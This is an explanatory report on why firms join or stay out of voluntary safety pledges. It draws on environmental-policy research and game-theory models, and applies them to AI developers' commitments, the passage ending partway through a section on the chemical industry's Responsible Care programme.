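# Who joins voluntary AI safety pledges, and who stays out

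## What a voluntary pledge is and why its membership matters

A voluntary pledge is a public promise by several firms to follow shared practices that no law requires in that form. Some pledges are still tied to a law. The EU Code of Practice of 2025, for example, offers one way of meeting duties that a statute imposes. Governments have used voluntary pledges since the mid-1980s, mostly to reduce pollution, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have signed a series of them since 2023. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a recent one, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with the US president on 29 September 2026. The accord calls for each company to have internal safety controls, a team that makes sure the controls work, an outside auditor and a board committee.

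A signatory is a firm that has formally joined a pledge. A holdout is a firm that could have joined but did not, whatever its reason. The convener is the government, trade association or firm that drafts the pledge and decides whom to invite.

Most of what researchers know about joining comes from environmental policy, where pledges are old and numerous enough to compare. The United States has perhaps 200 voluntary environmental programmes and the European Union more than 300. Coglianese and Nash (2016), in *Motivating Without Mandates*, reviewed the studies of such programmes and found mixed results, with small improvements from a few programmes and the best results where firms faced the threat of a binding rule. In their account, a programme's effectiveness depends on how many firms take part and how much taking part changes the average participant. Both depend on who joins. A pledge changes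 little if its signatories already did everything in the text, even when all of them keep it, and most of the problem remains if the firms with the worst practices stay away.

Outsiders also treat members differently. Coglianese and Nash cite studies in which government inspectors visited members of voluntary programmes less often than non-members, in one case even though the programme had never offered that benefit. Such treatment makes sense only if membership is a reliable sign of good conduct, which it often is not.

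### Three forms of pledge

An industry can start a pledge itself, with firms or their trade association writing the promise without direct input from government, as American chemical manufacturers did with Responsible Care. In a public voluntary programme, a government agency sets the terms and invites firms to accept them, as the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did with its 33/50 programme on toxic chemicals. In a negotiated agreement, government and firms settle the terms together. Chile negotiated such agreements with firms in various sectors to improve their compliance with environmental law. The agreements set clear targets and deadlines, trade associations monitored progress, and firms that fell short faced sanctions. According to Coglianese and Nash, researchers attribute the Chilean programme's success to these features and to the fairly robust regulation behind them.

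Negotiated agreements are rare in the United States. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2000), which uses the same three categories, cites a 1998 survey that counted 31 public programmes, 9 industry-started agreements and 2 negotiated ones. What membership shows about a firm depends partly on who wrote the terms. Firms that wrote their own probably chose terms they can live with, so their signatures are weak evidence that they are willing to change. A signature is somewhat stronger evidence when an agency wrote the terms, provided the terms require something of the firm.

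### How members can differ before they join

Suppose an outside reviewer scores the safety practices of ten AI developers from 0 to 100. Four score 75 and six score 45. The four higher scorers sign a pledge that describes what they already do, and a year later no firm has changed its practices. A journalist can truthfully report that members outperform non-members by 30 points, but the effect of joining, meaning the change in a firm's conduct that membership causes, is zero. The whole gap comes from self-selection, because the firms that chose to join already scored higher before they signed.

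Comparing members only with their own past is a weak test of a pledge. If a new testing tool raises every firm's score by 5 points during the year, the signatories rise from 75 to 80 and the pledge appears to have worked. Comparing their gain with the non-members' equal gain shows that it did nothing. Even this comparison assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the pledge, which is wrong if firms sign because they have already decided to improve. Coglianese and Nash add that governments rarely record a baseline before a programme begins, and that comparable figures for non-participants are scarce. Where figures do exist, they can undercut a programme's apparent success, as with the EPA's Strategic Goals Program, whose participants made most of the gains credited to it before it started.

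Self-selection can also run in the opposite direction. In adverse selection, the worst performers are the most likely to join, because membership hides their record. If four of the 45-point firms among the same ten developers sign, and membership raises each of their scores by 10 points, the signatories average 55. The six firms outside, four with 75 points and two with 45, average 65. Members then score 10 points lower than non-members on average, even though the pledge raised their scores.

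Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, starts from the fact that outsiders can seldom tell one firm's conduct from another's. Membership therefore acts as a form of insurance, which gives poor performers a reason to join. A firm facing a lawsuit or a protest can point to a recognised code as evidence that it took care, and if nobody checks the members, it gets this protection at almost no cost. Once covered, it may spend less on improvement than it would have done outside. Economists call this moral hazard. It arises after entry, so it is a harmful effect of joining rather than a form of selection.

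Mexico's Clean Industry Program shows how hard the resulting figures are to interpret. A plant that joined hired an outside auditor and agreed a plan to correct the violations the auditor found. After completing the plan, it received a certificate and two years free of inspections. Coglianese and Nash report that the programme tended to attract larger, dirtier plants that regulators had fined before. When the two years ended, members and non-members were equally likely to incur fines. The programme may have failed, or it may have succeeded with plants that would otherwise have kept breaking the rules more often than the rest.

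### Invitation, acceptance and compliance

A list of signatories results from three decisions. The convener chose whom to ask, each firm that was free to join chose whether to accept, and each signatory later kept the promise, broke it or left.

The invitation is the easiest of these to overlook, because conveners do not always publish it. For 33/50, Prakash writes in *Factors in Firms and Industries Affecting the Outcomes of Voluntary Measures* that the EPA contacted nearly 10,000 facilities and that 1,300 agreed to take part, so the other 8,700 or so were holdouts. We cannot count holdouts this way for the White House Accord, which has six names under it, because a developer missing from the list may have declined or may never have been invited. A firm that was never asked, and had no other way in, is not a holdout, and its absence is no evidence about its attitude to safety. The same caution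 applies when *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes the Seoul commitments of 2024 as pledges by "self-selected participants", since firms can select themselves only if they have the chance to sign.

Signing a pledge is weak evidence that a company will keep it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored signatories of the 2023 White House commitments on how fully they had carried them out, and the scores ranged from 13.3% to 83.3%. Environmental programmes had the same problem. The EPA's flagship programme, the National Environmental Performance Track, gave public recognition to facilities that promised to go beyond legal compliance. The agency's Inspector General found that many members had missed their commitments, and that some exceeded their sector's average for violations and toxic releases.

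Lenox sorts firms into four groups by whether they join a pledge and how they actually behave. Leaders join and do the work, while laggards join but don't do it. Free riders stay out and enjoy the industry's better reputation without contributing to it, while loners stay out but take comparable care on their own. Telling whether a holdout is a free rider or a loner therefore requires looking at its practices.

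### Why firms join and why they refuse

Researchers most often cite forestalling regulation as the motive for joining. Firms hope that acting early will persuade officials to postpone a binding rule or settle for a milder one, and formal models predict more voluntary action as the threat of regulation grows. Coglianese and Nash find general support for this. Participants tend to be larger than non-participants, release more toxic material and face more regulation. (Higher releases alone do not prove adverse selection, since a large plant emits more than a small one that takes the same care.) Lyon and Maxwell doubt that the threat explains everything. Companies joined many American climate programmes that began after Congress had blocked an energy tax, when no serious rule was in prospect. They describe the case of Johnson & Johnson, which received lighting seminars, an account representative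 at the EPA and a software database for comparing the running costs of electric motors. One company is weak evidence about motives in general, but the case shows that information and contact with peers can make joining worthwhile.

Firms also join to improve their reputation, and how much they gain depends on the pledge's design. If a chemical company's good conduct improves the public's view of all chemical companies, its rivals gain as much as it does. Prakash argues that a logo or certificate partly solves this problem because it lets outsiders tell members from non-members, so members get the credit. Coglianese and Nash note that firms that join do tend to spend more on advertising. Business customers can put more pressure on firms than consumers can. Ford required its suppliers to obtain certification under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, which made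 certification barely voluntary for them. Some firms also join to influence later law. According to Prakash, a technologically advanced company can gain if a strict voluntary standard becomes a legal one that its rivals find expensive to meet. Some managers also believe in the cause. A comparison of participants and non-participants in Performance Track found that participants had stronger management support for joining and tied their identity more closely to environmental excellence.

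The plainest reason to refuse is the burden of joining. Coglianese and Nash describe a "participation paradox" in which the programmes with the greatest benefits tend to attract the fewest members, because governments attach demanding entry conditions to generous rewards. Performance Track had about 575 members at its peak in 2008, from a potential pool of hundreds of thousands of facilities. But members surveyed said the rewards were quite small, so that may explain the low turnout as much as the entry conditions do. Negotiating terms can also take a long time. Under Project XL, in which the EPA relaxed rules for individual firms in return for better environmental results, negotiations took more than 20 months on average, and the agency stopped accepting proposals in 2003.

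Other firms fear the records a pledge might require them to create. ISO 14001 certification requires an outside audit, and American companies wanted legal privilege for the findings in case an auditor uncovered something incriminating, but the EPA did not grant it. Prakash blames this for the weak American response. By March 2001 the United States had 1,420 certified facilities, compared with 6,261 in Japan and 2,400 in Germany. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, lists trade secrets and the allocation of liability among the risks for AI developers of joining a coordinated promise to slow development.

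Rivalry can also keep a firm out, especially if it suspects the leaders of writing rules to suit themselves. After the heads of several American developers called for a slower pace in September 2026, the French developer Mistral replied that "some incumbents are using this moment to consolidate their market position", according to The Indian Express' *Sued for seeking 'safer AI'*. Mistral was objecting to proposed regulation, not a pledge, but a smaller firm could make much the same objection to a shared standard. A firm may also accept a pledge's aim but dislike its terms. Lenox suggests that some firms stay out because membership would disrupt their own management programmes.

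### The limits that antitrust law sets

Antitrust law, which protects competition, leaves signatories little room to punish free riders and promise-breakers by fining them or refusing to do business with them. Robert Pitofsky (1998), then chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, set out the limits in a speech, *Self Regulation and Antitrust*. He saw virtually no risk where firms announce guidelines without agreeing to follow them. An association may also tell the public which members have failed to comply, provided that it treats them fairly, because customers remain free to decide what to do with the information. Expulsion is usually lawful unless the group controls something that a firm needs to compete. The law treats collective boycotts more strictly. In 1941 the Supreme Court condemned dress designers who had jointly refused to supply shops that sold copies of their work, although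 the designers argued that they were suppressing piracy.

Lenox adds that fines are likely to worry antitrust authorities, and that a member can escape any penalty by leaving. Expulsion is therefore the main sanction, and it can deter only laggards that have joined and value their membership.

The content of a pledge matters as much as its enforcement. Holland & Knight warn that a court could treat an agreement among AI developers to slow down as a restriction of output, which judges may strike down without weighing its benefits. Joint investment in safety research, with each company setting its own timetable, would look very different to a court. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust action may deter developers from working together on safety, even where that fear has little legal basis.

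That possibility has since become a lawsuit. On 18 September 2026, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (called xAI in other sources) in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies' public statements in favour of a slowdown amount to an illegal agreement that makes subscriptions less valuable, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). In November the judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026).

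## How a partial coalition forms and why high-cost firms stay out

Antitrust law leaves signatories few ways to punish a rival that stays out, so a pledge lasts only if its members prefer staying to leaving. Economists have studied this problem mostly in agreements to cut pollution. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, built a model that later researchers have extended. Its logic also applies to other pledges that firms sign to avoid regulation.

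### A target for the industry, with a tax in reserve

In the model, a regulator limits an industry's total emissions and imposes no tax if the firms meet the limit voluntarily. Otherwise, every firm pays a tax on its emissions, at a rate high enough to bring the industry down to the limit. Each firm first decides whether to join the coalition. The members then cut their emissions enough to meet the limit, while outsiders make no cuts. Because the tax falls on every firm or on none, outsiders escape it too, so each firm would prefer that the others make the cuts.

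Dawson and Segerson's 2003 revision of the paper gives an example with two identical firms. A firm that emits *e* units earns 100 − (10 − *e*)² dollars, so without any policy each emits 10 units and earns $100. The regulator wants total emissions of 16 instead of 20. With a tax of $4 a unit, each firm would emit 8 units and earn $96 before tax and $64 after. If both firms join a voluntary agreement, each emits 8 units, pays no tax and keeps $96. If only one joins, it has to cut its emissions to 6 units and earns $84, while the other still emits 10 and earns $100.

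The two firms won't both stay members, because either could leave and raise its profit from $96 to $100. But a sole member stays, because leaving would trigger the tax and reduce its profit from $84 to $64. So one firm joins and makes the entire four-unit cut. This is wasteful, since it costs more for one firm to cut four units than for two firms to cut two units each. The firms' combined profit is $184, while under the tax it would be $192 before tax payments.

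### The stability condition

The general rule comes from research on cartels, which face the same problem of members slipping away. Let P(*k*) be a member's profit when *k* firms join, and O(*k*) an outsider's profit. A coalition of *k* firms is stable when both of these hold:

- P(*k*) ≥ O(*k* − 1), so no member gains by leaving.
- O(*k*) ≥ P(*k* + 1), so no outsider gains by joining.

A member's profit rises with the number of members, because they share the work of meeting the target. Below some minimum number, members would earn more under the tax, so the agreement dissolves. Above that minimum, any one member can leave and earn an outsider's profit while the rest carry on. Every member stays only when membership is exactly at the minimum, because one departure would then end the agreement. Outsiders have no reason to join, since they would be paying for a target that others already meet.

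Dawson and Segerson prove that such a coalition always exists. If every firm joined, each would make the same cuts as under the tax but wouldn't pay the tax, so at least one coalition size is profitable.

An agreement that nobody joins can also be stable. Suppose the regulator in the two-firm example wants emissions of 12 instead of 16. A sole member would have to cut its emissions to 2 units and would earn $36, the same as under the tax, so it gains nothing by joining alone. Because every firm does at least as well with the agreement as without it, Dawson and Segerson expect firms to settle on the successful outcome, but the stability condition doesn't guarantee that they will. Much of a convener's work may therefore be persuading each firm that enough others will sign.

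The two versions of the paper differ on whether full membership can be stable. The 2000 version treats membership as a share of the industry that can take any value. Members then do only as well as they would under the tax, and full membership is never stable. The 2003 version counts whole firms, and full membership is stable if a single departure would make the agreement unprofitable for the remaining members. This is more likely in a small industry, so the 2003 version is the better guide to an industry with only a few leading firms.

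Neither version shows which firms will join, because both assume that all firms are identical. In a note, Dawson and Segerson consider two firms with different costs of cutting emissions and find that either one can end up as the sole member. The claim that high-cost firms stay out therefore needs a further argument.

### Five firms and one pledge

Suppose a government will regulate an industry of five firms unless at least three of them sign a pledge. Regulation would cost each firm 10. Signing requires a firm to change how it works, which costs some firms more than others. A signatory bears this cost even if too few firms sign to prevent regulation.

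| Firm | Cost of signing | Cost after a members-only benefit of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −3 |
| B | 4 | −1 |
| C | 6 | 1 |
| D | 9 | 4 |
| E | 14 | 9 |

Without the benefit, any three of the first four firms form a stable coalition. If D left a coalition of B, C and D, only two signatures would remain and regulation would follow, so D would pay 10 instead of 9. B and C would lose even more by leaving. A pays nothing as an outsider and would pay 2 as a fourth member, so it stays out. The same reasoning holds for the other three possible coalitions.

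It is also stable for no firm to sign. Regulation then costs each firm 10, and a firm that signed alone would bear the cost of signing as well. One or two signatures aren't stable, because they don't prevent regulation and a signatory would save the cost of signing by withdrawing. Four or five aren't stable either, because any member could withdraw and save that cost without triggering regulation.

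Firm E never signs because signing would cost it 14, while the regulation would cost it only 10. It therefore prefers the regulation even when its signature would prevent it. When its signature would make no difference, E would bear the cost of signing and gain nothing.

The stable coalitions differ considerably in total cost. A, B and C pay 12, while B, C and D pay 19. The stability condition doesn't select the cheaper group, and the firm with the lowest cost may free-ride. High cost keeps E out in every case, but cost doesn't determine which of the other four firms join.

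If signing also brings a members-only benefit of 5, such as a good reputation or lighter inspection, A and B sign whatever the others do, because the benefit exceeds their costs. The outcome in which nobody signs is therefore no longer possible. One more signature is needed, and C, D or E could provide it, since their net costs of 1, 4 and 9 are all below the 10 they would lose to regulation. Once one of them signs, the other two stay out, because regulation is no longer coming and signing would still have a net cost. If the benefit were more than 6, C would also sign whatever the others did, and the pledge would succeed without any firm having to consider whether its signature was decisive.

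Some governments offer such benefits. *The Design of Voluntary Agreements in Oligopolistic Markets* (Brau and Carraro, 2009) cites Denmark, where energy-intensive firms that sign an energy-saving agreement pay much less carbon tax, and the United Kingdom, where firms that signed climate agreements received an 80% reduction in an energy levy.

### Free riders and high-cost holdouts

If firms A, B and C have signed a pledge, D and E may stay out for different reasons. D is a free rider. It would sign if the pledge would otherwise fail, but it stays out because the pledge can survive without it. E is a high-cost holdout and would refuse even if its refusal made the pledge fail. The list of signatories alone doesn't distinguish the two. For example, Meta's refusal to sign the EU Code of Practice in 2025 doesn't by itself show whether Meta was a free rider or a high-cost holdout.

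A convener needs different remedies for free riders and high-cost firms. Raising the participation threshold, the smallest number of signatories with which a pledge achieves its purpose, brings in free riders. If the government demands four signatures instead of three, A, B, C and D can form a stable coalition, because the pledge would fail if any of them left. If it demands five, E refuses, the pledge fails and all five firms pay for regulation. To bring in E, the convener has to make signing cheaper, offer a members-only benefit or threaten a rule that would cost E more than 14.

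Treaties routinely require a minimum number of participants. In a count of 122 multilateral environmental agreements cited by Brau and Carraro, only 2 had no such rule, and 22 required every negotiating country to ratify.

The result about E depends on two assumptions, one of which is that regulation would cost every firm the same. If the rule required the same practices as the pledge, a firm that found the pledge expensive would probably find the rule expensive too. E would then face a cost of about 14 either way, so it might as well sign when its signature was decisive. A high-cost firm therefore has the most reason to stay out when the pledge would demand more of it than the likely rule.

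The other assumption is that the threat of regulation is certain. Suppose the firms think there is only a 50% chance that the government will regulate. The expected cost of regulation falls to 5, so only A and B would sign to avoid it, and the pledge falls short of the three signatures it needs. C and D now stay out, although their own costs haven't changed. A firm may therefore refuse to sign because it doubts the government will act, and not only because the pledge is costly.

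Firm size may also matter. Dawson and Segerson quote a 1997 European Environment Agency survey that found extensive free riding among small and medium-sized firms in agreements run through trade associations. The agency thought this might do little harm to environmental results but could threaten the stability of the agreements. A small firm's absence seldom decides whether a target is met, so small firms have less reason to fear that staying out will trigger regulation.

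### Firms that compete in the same market

Brau and Carraro drop the simplification, used so far, that a signatory's costs have no effect on its rivals' sales. In their model, identical firms sell the same product, and signing lowers a firm's expected costs, for instance because the regulator offers tax relief or technical help. The reduction grows with the number of signatories and with how much they do. A share of the reduction, between zero and one, spills over to firms that don't sign.

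Nobody signs if outsiders receive the whole benefit, but if they receive less, every firm can end up signing once membership passes a critical number. Past that number, signatories have lower costs than outsiders and can take sales from them, so an outsider that was free-riding starts losing customers and does better to join. A partial coalition, the normal outcome in Dawson and Segerson's model, doesn't last here.

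Signatories have lower production costs than outsiders only if they number more than *δ*/(1 − *β*), where *β* is the share of the benefit that spills over to outsiders and *δ* is the cost of taking part relative to the gain from each other member. If *δ* is 0.5 and half the benefit spills over, two members are enough. If 90% spills over, the group needs more than five. Signatories also pay for their own emissions cuts, so joining becomes profitable only in a larger group, and in a small industry the number required may exceed the number of firms. A convener can help by announcing that the agreement takes effect only above a certain membership, so that early signatories don't risk being bound by it when too few others join.

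Brau and Carraro find that no firm signs when the benefit is fully shared, whereas in Dawson and Segerson's model some firms do. Brau and Carraro attribute the difference to what members expect to happen when one of them leaves. In Dawson and Segerson's model, the whole agreement collapses if a firm leaves the smallest profitable coalition, so members stay to prevent that. Brau and Carraro's firms take the other firms' choices as given, so a member that leaves expects the rest to continue. When Brau and Carraro add the collapse to their own model, they get the same partial coalition as Dawson and Segerson.

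The five-firm example also depends on a sharp threshold, since the third signature averts regulation completely. Suppose instead that each signature lowered the chance of regulation by 20 percentage points. A firm's own signature would then save it 2 in expected costs. A would be indifferent and the other four would refuse, so the pledge would attract at most one member. Governments seldom announce how many signatures would satisfy them. When they don't, the threat of regulation alone probably sustains fewer signatures than the threshold models suggest, and pledges have to rely more on members-only benefits to attract firms.

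Competition also gives members a reason to keep others out. In Brau and Carraro's model, signatories profit from their cost advantage only while some rivals lack it, so they may prefer a partial coalition to a complete one. They therefore advise regulators to insist on open membership, and cite a French packaging-waste scheme from which European competition officials removed a term that reserved some advantages for the original members.

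### When nobody audits the members

All the results above assume that a firm that signs keeps its promises. McEvoy and Stranlund (2007), in *Costly Enforcement of Voluntary Environmental Agreements with Industries*, point out that economists' term for a stable coalition, a "self-enforcing agreement", is misleading because members who don't want to leave may still break their promises. If outsiders can't easily observe emissions and the government can't easily reverse its decision to hold back the tax, a firm may sign to help avert the tax and then cut its emissions less than it promised.

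Without audits, the prediction about who joins can reverse. Suppose signing now costs each of the five firms only 1, for the paperwork, because nobody checks what they do afterwards. Suppose also that membership gives a firm cover against critics and lawsuits. This cover is worth nothing to A and B, which have good practices, but it is worth 2 to C, 4 to D and 6 to E, whose practices are furthest from what the pledge describes. C, D and E now sign whatever the others do, and E, which never signed the audited pledge, gains the most. The three signatures avert regulation, so A and B stay out because signing would cost them 1 for no gain.

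We would expect this adverse selection from Lenox's insurance argument, and the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme offers some evidence of it. The reversal occurs only if outsiders treat membership as a sign of good conduct and the government counts signatures without looking at what signatories do. If critics learn that the pledge is empty, signing no longer protects firms, and the worst performers have no more reason to sign than anyone else.

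McEvoy and Stranlund model an agreement whose members fund an independent auditor, who inspects some of them at random and fines those that exceed their limit. The chance of inspection has to be high enough to make cheating unprofitable, and it can be lower if the fine is larger or the group is bigger. With ten firms in the industry, a threatened tax of 4 a unit and a fine of 40 for each unit over the limit, each member of a group of five would have to face a 20% chance of inspection. In a group of eight, the chance would have to be only 12.5%, because each member has less to cut and so less to gain by cheating.

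Auditing makes agreements harder to form. Even if every firm joins, the tax each one avoids must cover its share of the auditing cost, or the firms will prefer the tax. But the agreements that do form have more members than they would if enforcement were free, because membership is worthwhile only in a larger group once each firm also pays for inspections. The model assumes that an audit reveals a firm's compliance without error, which is plausible for emissions from a chimney but less plausible for a promise to assess an AI model's risks with care.

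### Strict terms or wide membership

A pledge can set a strict target for the industry as a whole or strict requirements for each signatory, and the two affect membership differently.

A stricter industry-wide target requires more members. In the simplified version of Dawson and Segerson's model that McEvoy and Stranlund use, the share of firms that joins is √(*r*/(2 − *r*)), where *r* is the fraction by which the industry has to cut its emissions. A cut of a quarter needs about 38% of the firms, a cut of half needs 58%, and a cut of nine tenths needs 90%. A more demanding target comes with a heavier threatened tax, so firms will accept a larger burden to avoid it. But each member's burden grows faster than the burden firms will accept, so the coalition has to be larger to spread it. The share that joins doesn't depend on the number of firms in the industry. Dawson and Segerson had already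 shown that the same share of firms free rides in a large industry as in a small one, provided the target is equally demanding.

Stricter terms for each signatory instead drive out the firms that find them most expensive. Suppose the convener in the five-firm example can adjust the terms and always requires every willing firm to sign, so that none can free-ride. The table shows the strictest terms that groups of different sizes would accept to avoid a regulation costing 10, with the original terms counted as 1. Total effort is the number of members multiplied by the strictness of the terms.

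| Members | Strictest terms, if cost rises in proportion | Total effort | Strictest terms, if cost rises with the square | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2.5 | 5.0 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| A to C | 1.7 | 5.0 | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| A to D | 1.1 | 4.4 | 1.1 | 4.2 |
| A to E | 0.7 | 3.6 | 0.8 | 4.2 |

The right balance between strictness and membership depends on how quickly a firm's costs rise as the terms get stricter, which conveners rarely know in advance. If doubling the strictness doubles a firm's cost, a strict pledge among a few firms achieves more than a looser one among many, because bringing in D and E means weakening the terms so much that total effort falls from 5.0 to 3.6. If doubling the strictness quadruples the cost, as it might when firms take the easy steps first, the looser pledge achieves more.

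It also depends on where the harm comes from. Adding up effort makes sense for pollution, because each tonne does the same harm whoever emits it. If the main danger is a single careless developer, a modest promise from firm E may reduce the danger more than extra care from firm A.

Brau and Carraro reach a more optimistic conclusion. In their model, signatories that choose their own level of effort do too little, because part of the benefit goes to their competitors. A compulsory minimum corrects this, and if cutting emissions is cheap enough, it raises the firms' profits as well as the environmental gain. Every firm still signs. But all the firms in the model are identical, so it has no high-cost firms that the minimum could drive away. Coglianese and Nash's participation paradox, in which programmes with demanding entry conditions attract few members, arises when firms differ.

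### Laboratory tests

Experiments in which people play for money can test whether coalitions form as the models predict, although students are only a rough substitute for companies. McEvoy's *Not It* tests what happens when players can publicly opt out one after another. If a pledge needs only some of the group, each player has an incentive to refuse quickly and leave the burden to those who haven't yet decided.

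Each group of ten players had 60 seconds per round, and everyone could see how many others had joined, refused or not yet chosen. Groups were reshuffled over 13 rounds, and each version of the game produced 52 group results. In the low-cost version, contributing cost 7 experimental dollars and the coalition needed three members. With exactly three, a member earned 10 and an outsider 17. If the coalition failed, everyone earned 8. In the high-cost version, contributing cost about 15 and the coalition needed six members. With exactly six, a member earned about 11 and an outsider 26.

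Coalitions formed in 96.2% of the low-cost rounds and 61.5% of the high-cost rounds. The predicted order of play, in which all refusals come before any signatures, never occurred in the low-cost game and occurred in only four rounds of the high-cost game. In the low-cost game, most early movers joined, and the would-be free riders waited to see whether others would form the coalition. Successful coalitions had 4.26 members on average, more than the three they needed. In the high-cost game, at least half of the players in each of the first four positions opted out, and 88% of the successful coalitions had exactly six members.

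With the higher threshold, coalitions were larger when they formed but failed to form more often. Counting failed coalitions as zero, the average number of contributors per round was about the same, at 4.10 in the low-cost game and 3.81 in the high-cost one. McEvoy can't say which change caused the failures, because the cost, the threshold and the free riders' advantage all rose together. He suggests that some players may have blocked a profitable coalition out of spite, to stop others from free-riding on it. The stability condition leaves out that motive because it assumes that firms compare only their own profits.

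Ball, Sarangi and Upadhyay (2025), in *Coalitions Improve the Coordination and Provision of Public Goods*, studied self-selection more directly. They put 108 participants into groups of six and gave each person 10 units to keep or contribute to a common project. In the first eight rounds, everyone decided alone. In the next 12, players could first join a coalition, whose members held a binding majority vote on whether all of them would contribute.

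In the coalition rounds, the experimenters also based part of each player's pay on the earnings of the worst-off group member, to give players different degrees of concern for others. The weight on a player's own earnings was 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. Each unit contributed returned either 0.3 or 0.7 units to each group member. In theory, a player joins if the weight on their own earnings is no higher than the return. Players with a weight of 0.2 should therefore always join, those with 0.5 should join only when the return is 0.7, and those with 0.8 should never join.

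Coalition members contributed 94% of the time and outsiders 24%, compared with 55% in the rounds without coalitions. Contributions fell over time in the early rounds, as they usually do in such games, but did not fall once players could form coalitions. Players alone in a coalition voted to contribute 12% of the time, compared with 94.7% for players in coalitions of six.

The 70-point gap between members and outsiders reflects both self-selection and the effect of the binding vote. Comparing the later rounds with the earlier ones doesn't isolate the effect of the coalitions either, because the later rounds also introduced the adjusted pay. Most voluntary pledges also lack the binding vote that stopped members of Ball and colleagues' coalition from promising to contribute and then keeping the money.

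### Models of AI development

Another reason for AI developers to stay out of a pledge is that a firm that spends time on safety may lose a race to a rival that doesn't. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) list five factors that make developers more likely to cooperate: trust that others will cooperate, a large gain when everyone does, a small loss for a firm that cooperates alone, a small gain for a firm that doesn't cooperate when others do, and a large loss when nobody cooperates.

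Most items on the list have a counterpart in the five-firm example. The loss from cooperating alone is the cost a signatory bears when the pledge fails, the advantage from letting others down is the cost a free rider saves, and the loss when nobody cooperates is the 10 that regulation costs each firm. Trust determines whether three firms sign or none do. The list gives no weights, so it can't be used to predict which firm will sign and is more useful for finding what a pledge lacks.

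*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2022) models a race in which developers choose between safe work and faster, riskier work, and over time copy whichever strategy is more successful. Punishing all risk-taking can backfire in this model, because in some races the benefits of speed outweigh the dangers. Developers can therefore choose whether to commit to safety, and only those that commit and then break their word are punished. This gives good results for society across the short races studied. The finding depends on other developers or an institution being able to detect and punish broken commitments. Antitrust law makes punishment by competitors risky, so an institution is the more realistic enforcer.

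A pledge can also change what the winner of the race receives. Under a "windfall clause", a developer promises to give away a large part of any extremely high profits from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds this promise to a model in which firms cut corners on safety to win. A smaller prize makes cutting corners less tempting, so a firm can gain from joining if the added safety outweighs the money it would give away.

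Suppose two evenly matched firms compete for a prize of 100, with a 40% chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. Each firm's expected gain is 30. If both promise to donate a tenth of the prize and the chance of disaster falls to 20%, each can expect 36 and has reason to join. If it falls only to 35%, each can expect about 29 and does better to refuse. Bova and colleagues find that firms join more often when the competition is more dangerous, since there is more risk to remove. That depends on firms recognising the danger and expecting to bear the loss themselves. A developer that thinks the risk is small, or that others would suffer most of the harm, has little reason to join.

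## Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme resembles the unaudited pledge in the five-firm example, in which the firms with the worst practices had the most reason to sign. For about its first 15 years, members did not have to let outsiders check their practices. American chemical plants had to report their toxic emissions to the government, so researchers could compare members with non-members, which they can rarely do for other pledges.

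### A code written after Bhopal

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Shares in other chemical companies also lost value, according to Lenox. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, while unfavourable opinion rose from 40% to 58%. The industry's polls also showed that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from the rest. A company with a good safety record could therefore do little on its own to repair its reputation.

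The industry's main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (now the American Chemistry Council), adopted Responsible Care in October 1989. Sulphuric acid producers had founded the association in 1872 to protect its members from harmful regulation. By the late 1990s its roughly 180 members accounted for most of the industry's output. The programme had ten principles and six codes. The codes listed more than 100 management practices, covering emergency planning with local communities, pollution prevention, process safety, employees' health, distribution and customers' handling of products.

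The codes prescribed activities but did not specify results. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but gave no figure. King and Lenox point out that a company could have complied by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices. Each firm set its own targets, assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never done so. It relied instead on meetings at which executives could embarrass a company that lagged behind, which one board member described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

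American nuclear operators had stronger enforcement behind their self-regulation. Their industry body twice gave the government regulator its assessment of a member. The regulator then did its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox cite research describing the nuclear programme as highly successful, but the programme also covered fewer companies, and regulation limited competition among them.

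### Membership as a by-product

The trade association required every member to adopt Responsible Care, so a company could not get the association's lobbying and public relations without accepting the codes. Signing is therefore weaker evidence of a firm's attitude to safety than it would have been if the pledge had stood alone.

Most participants never made a separate decision to join. In Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an early version of a study published in 2013, 89% of participating plants belonged to firms that were already in the association in 1988 and 1989, compared with 5% of nonparticipating plants. Membership also changed little from year to year. A plant that was average in other respects had an estimated 91% chance of participating if it had participated the year before, and a chance of under 2% if it had not. For most of these firms, the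 choice in 1989 was therefore whether the codes were burdensome enough to justify leaving.

### Which companies belonged

King and Lenox expected members to be large firms, firms that made little besides chemicals and firms with well-known brands, because these had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. They also expected heavy polluters to join. A firm that polluted more than others in its line of business could learn cheap improvements from its peers and needed more protection against lawsuits and critics. A firm in a dirty sector ran a higher risk of a harmful accident, however well it managed its plants.

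They tested these predictions on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms, using reports to the EPA's Toxics Release Inventory from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The participants owned about a third of the plants.

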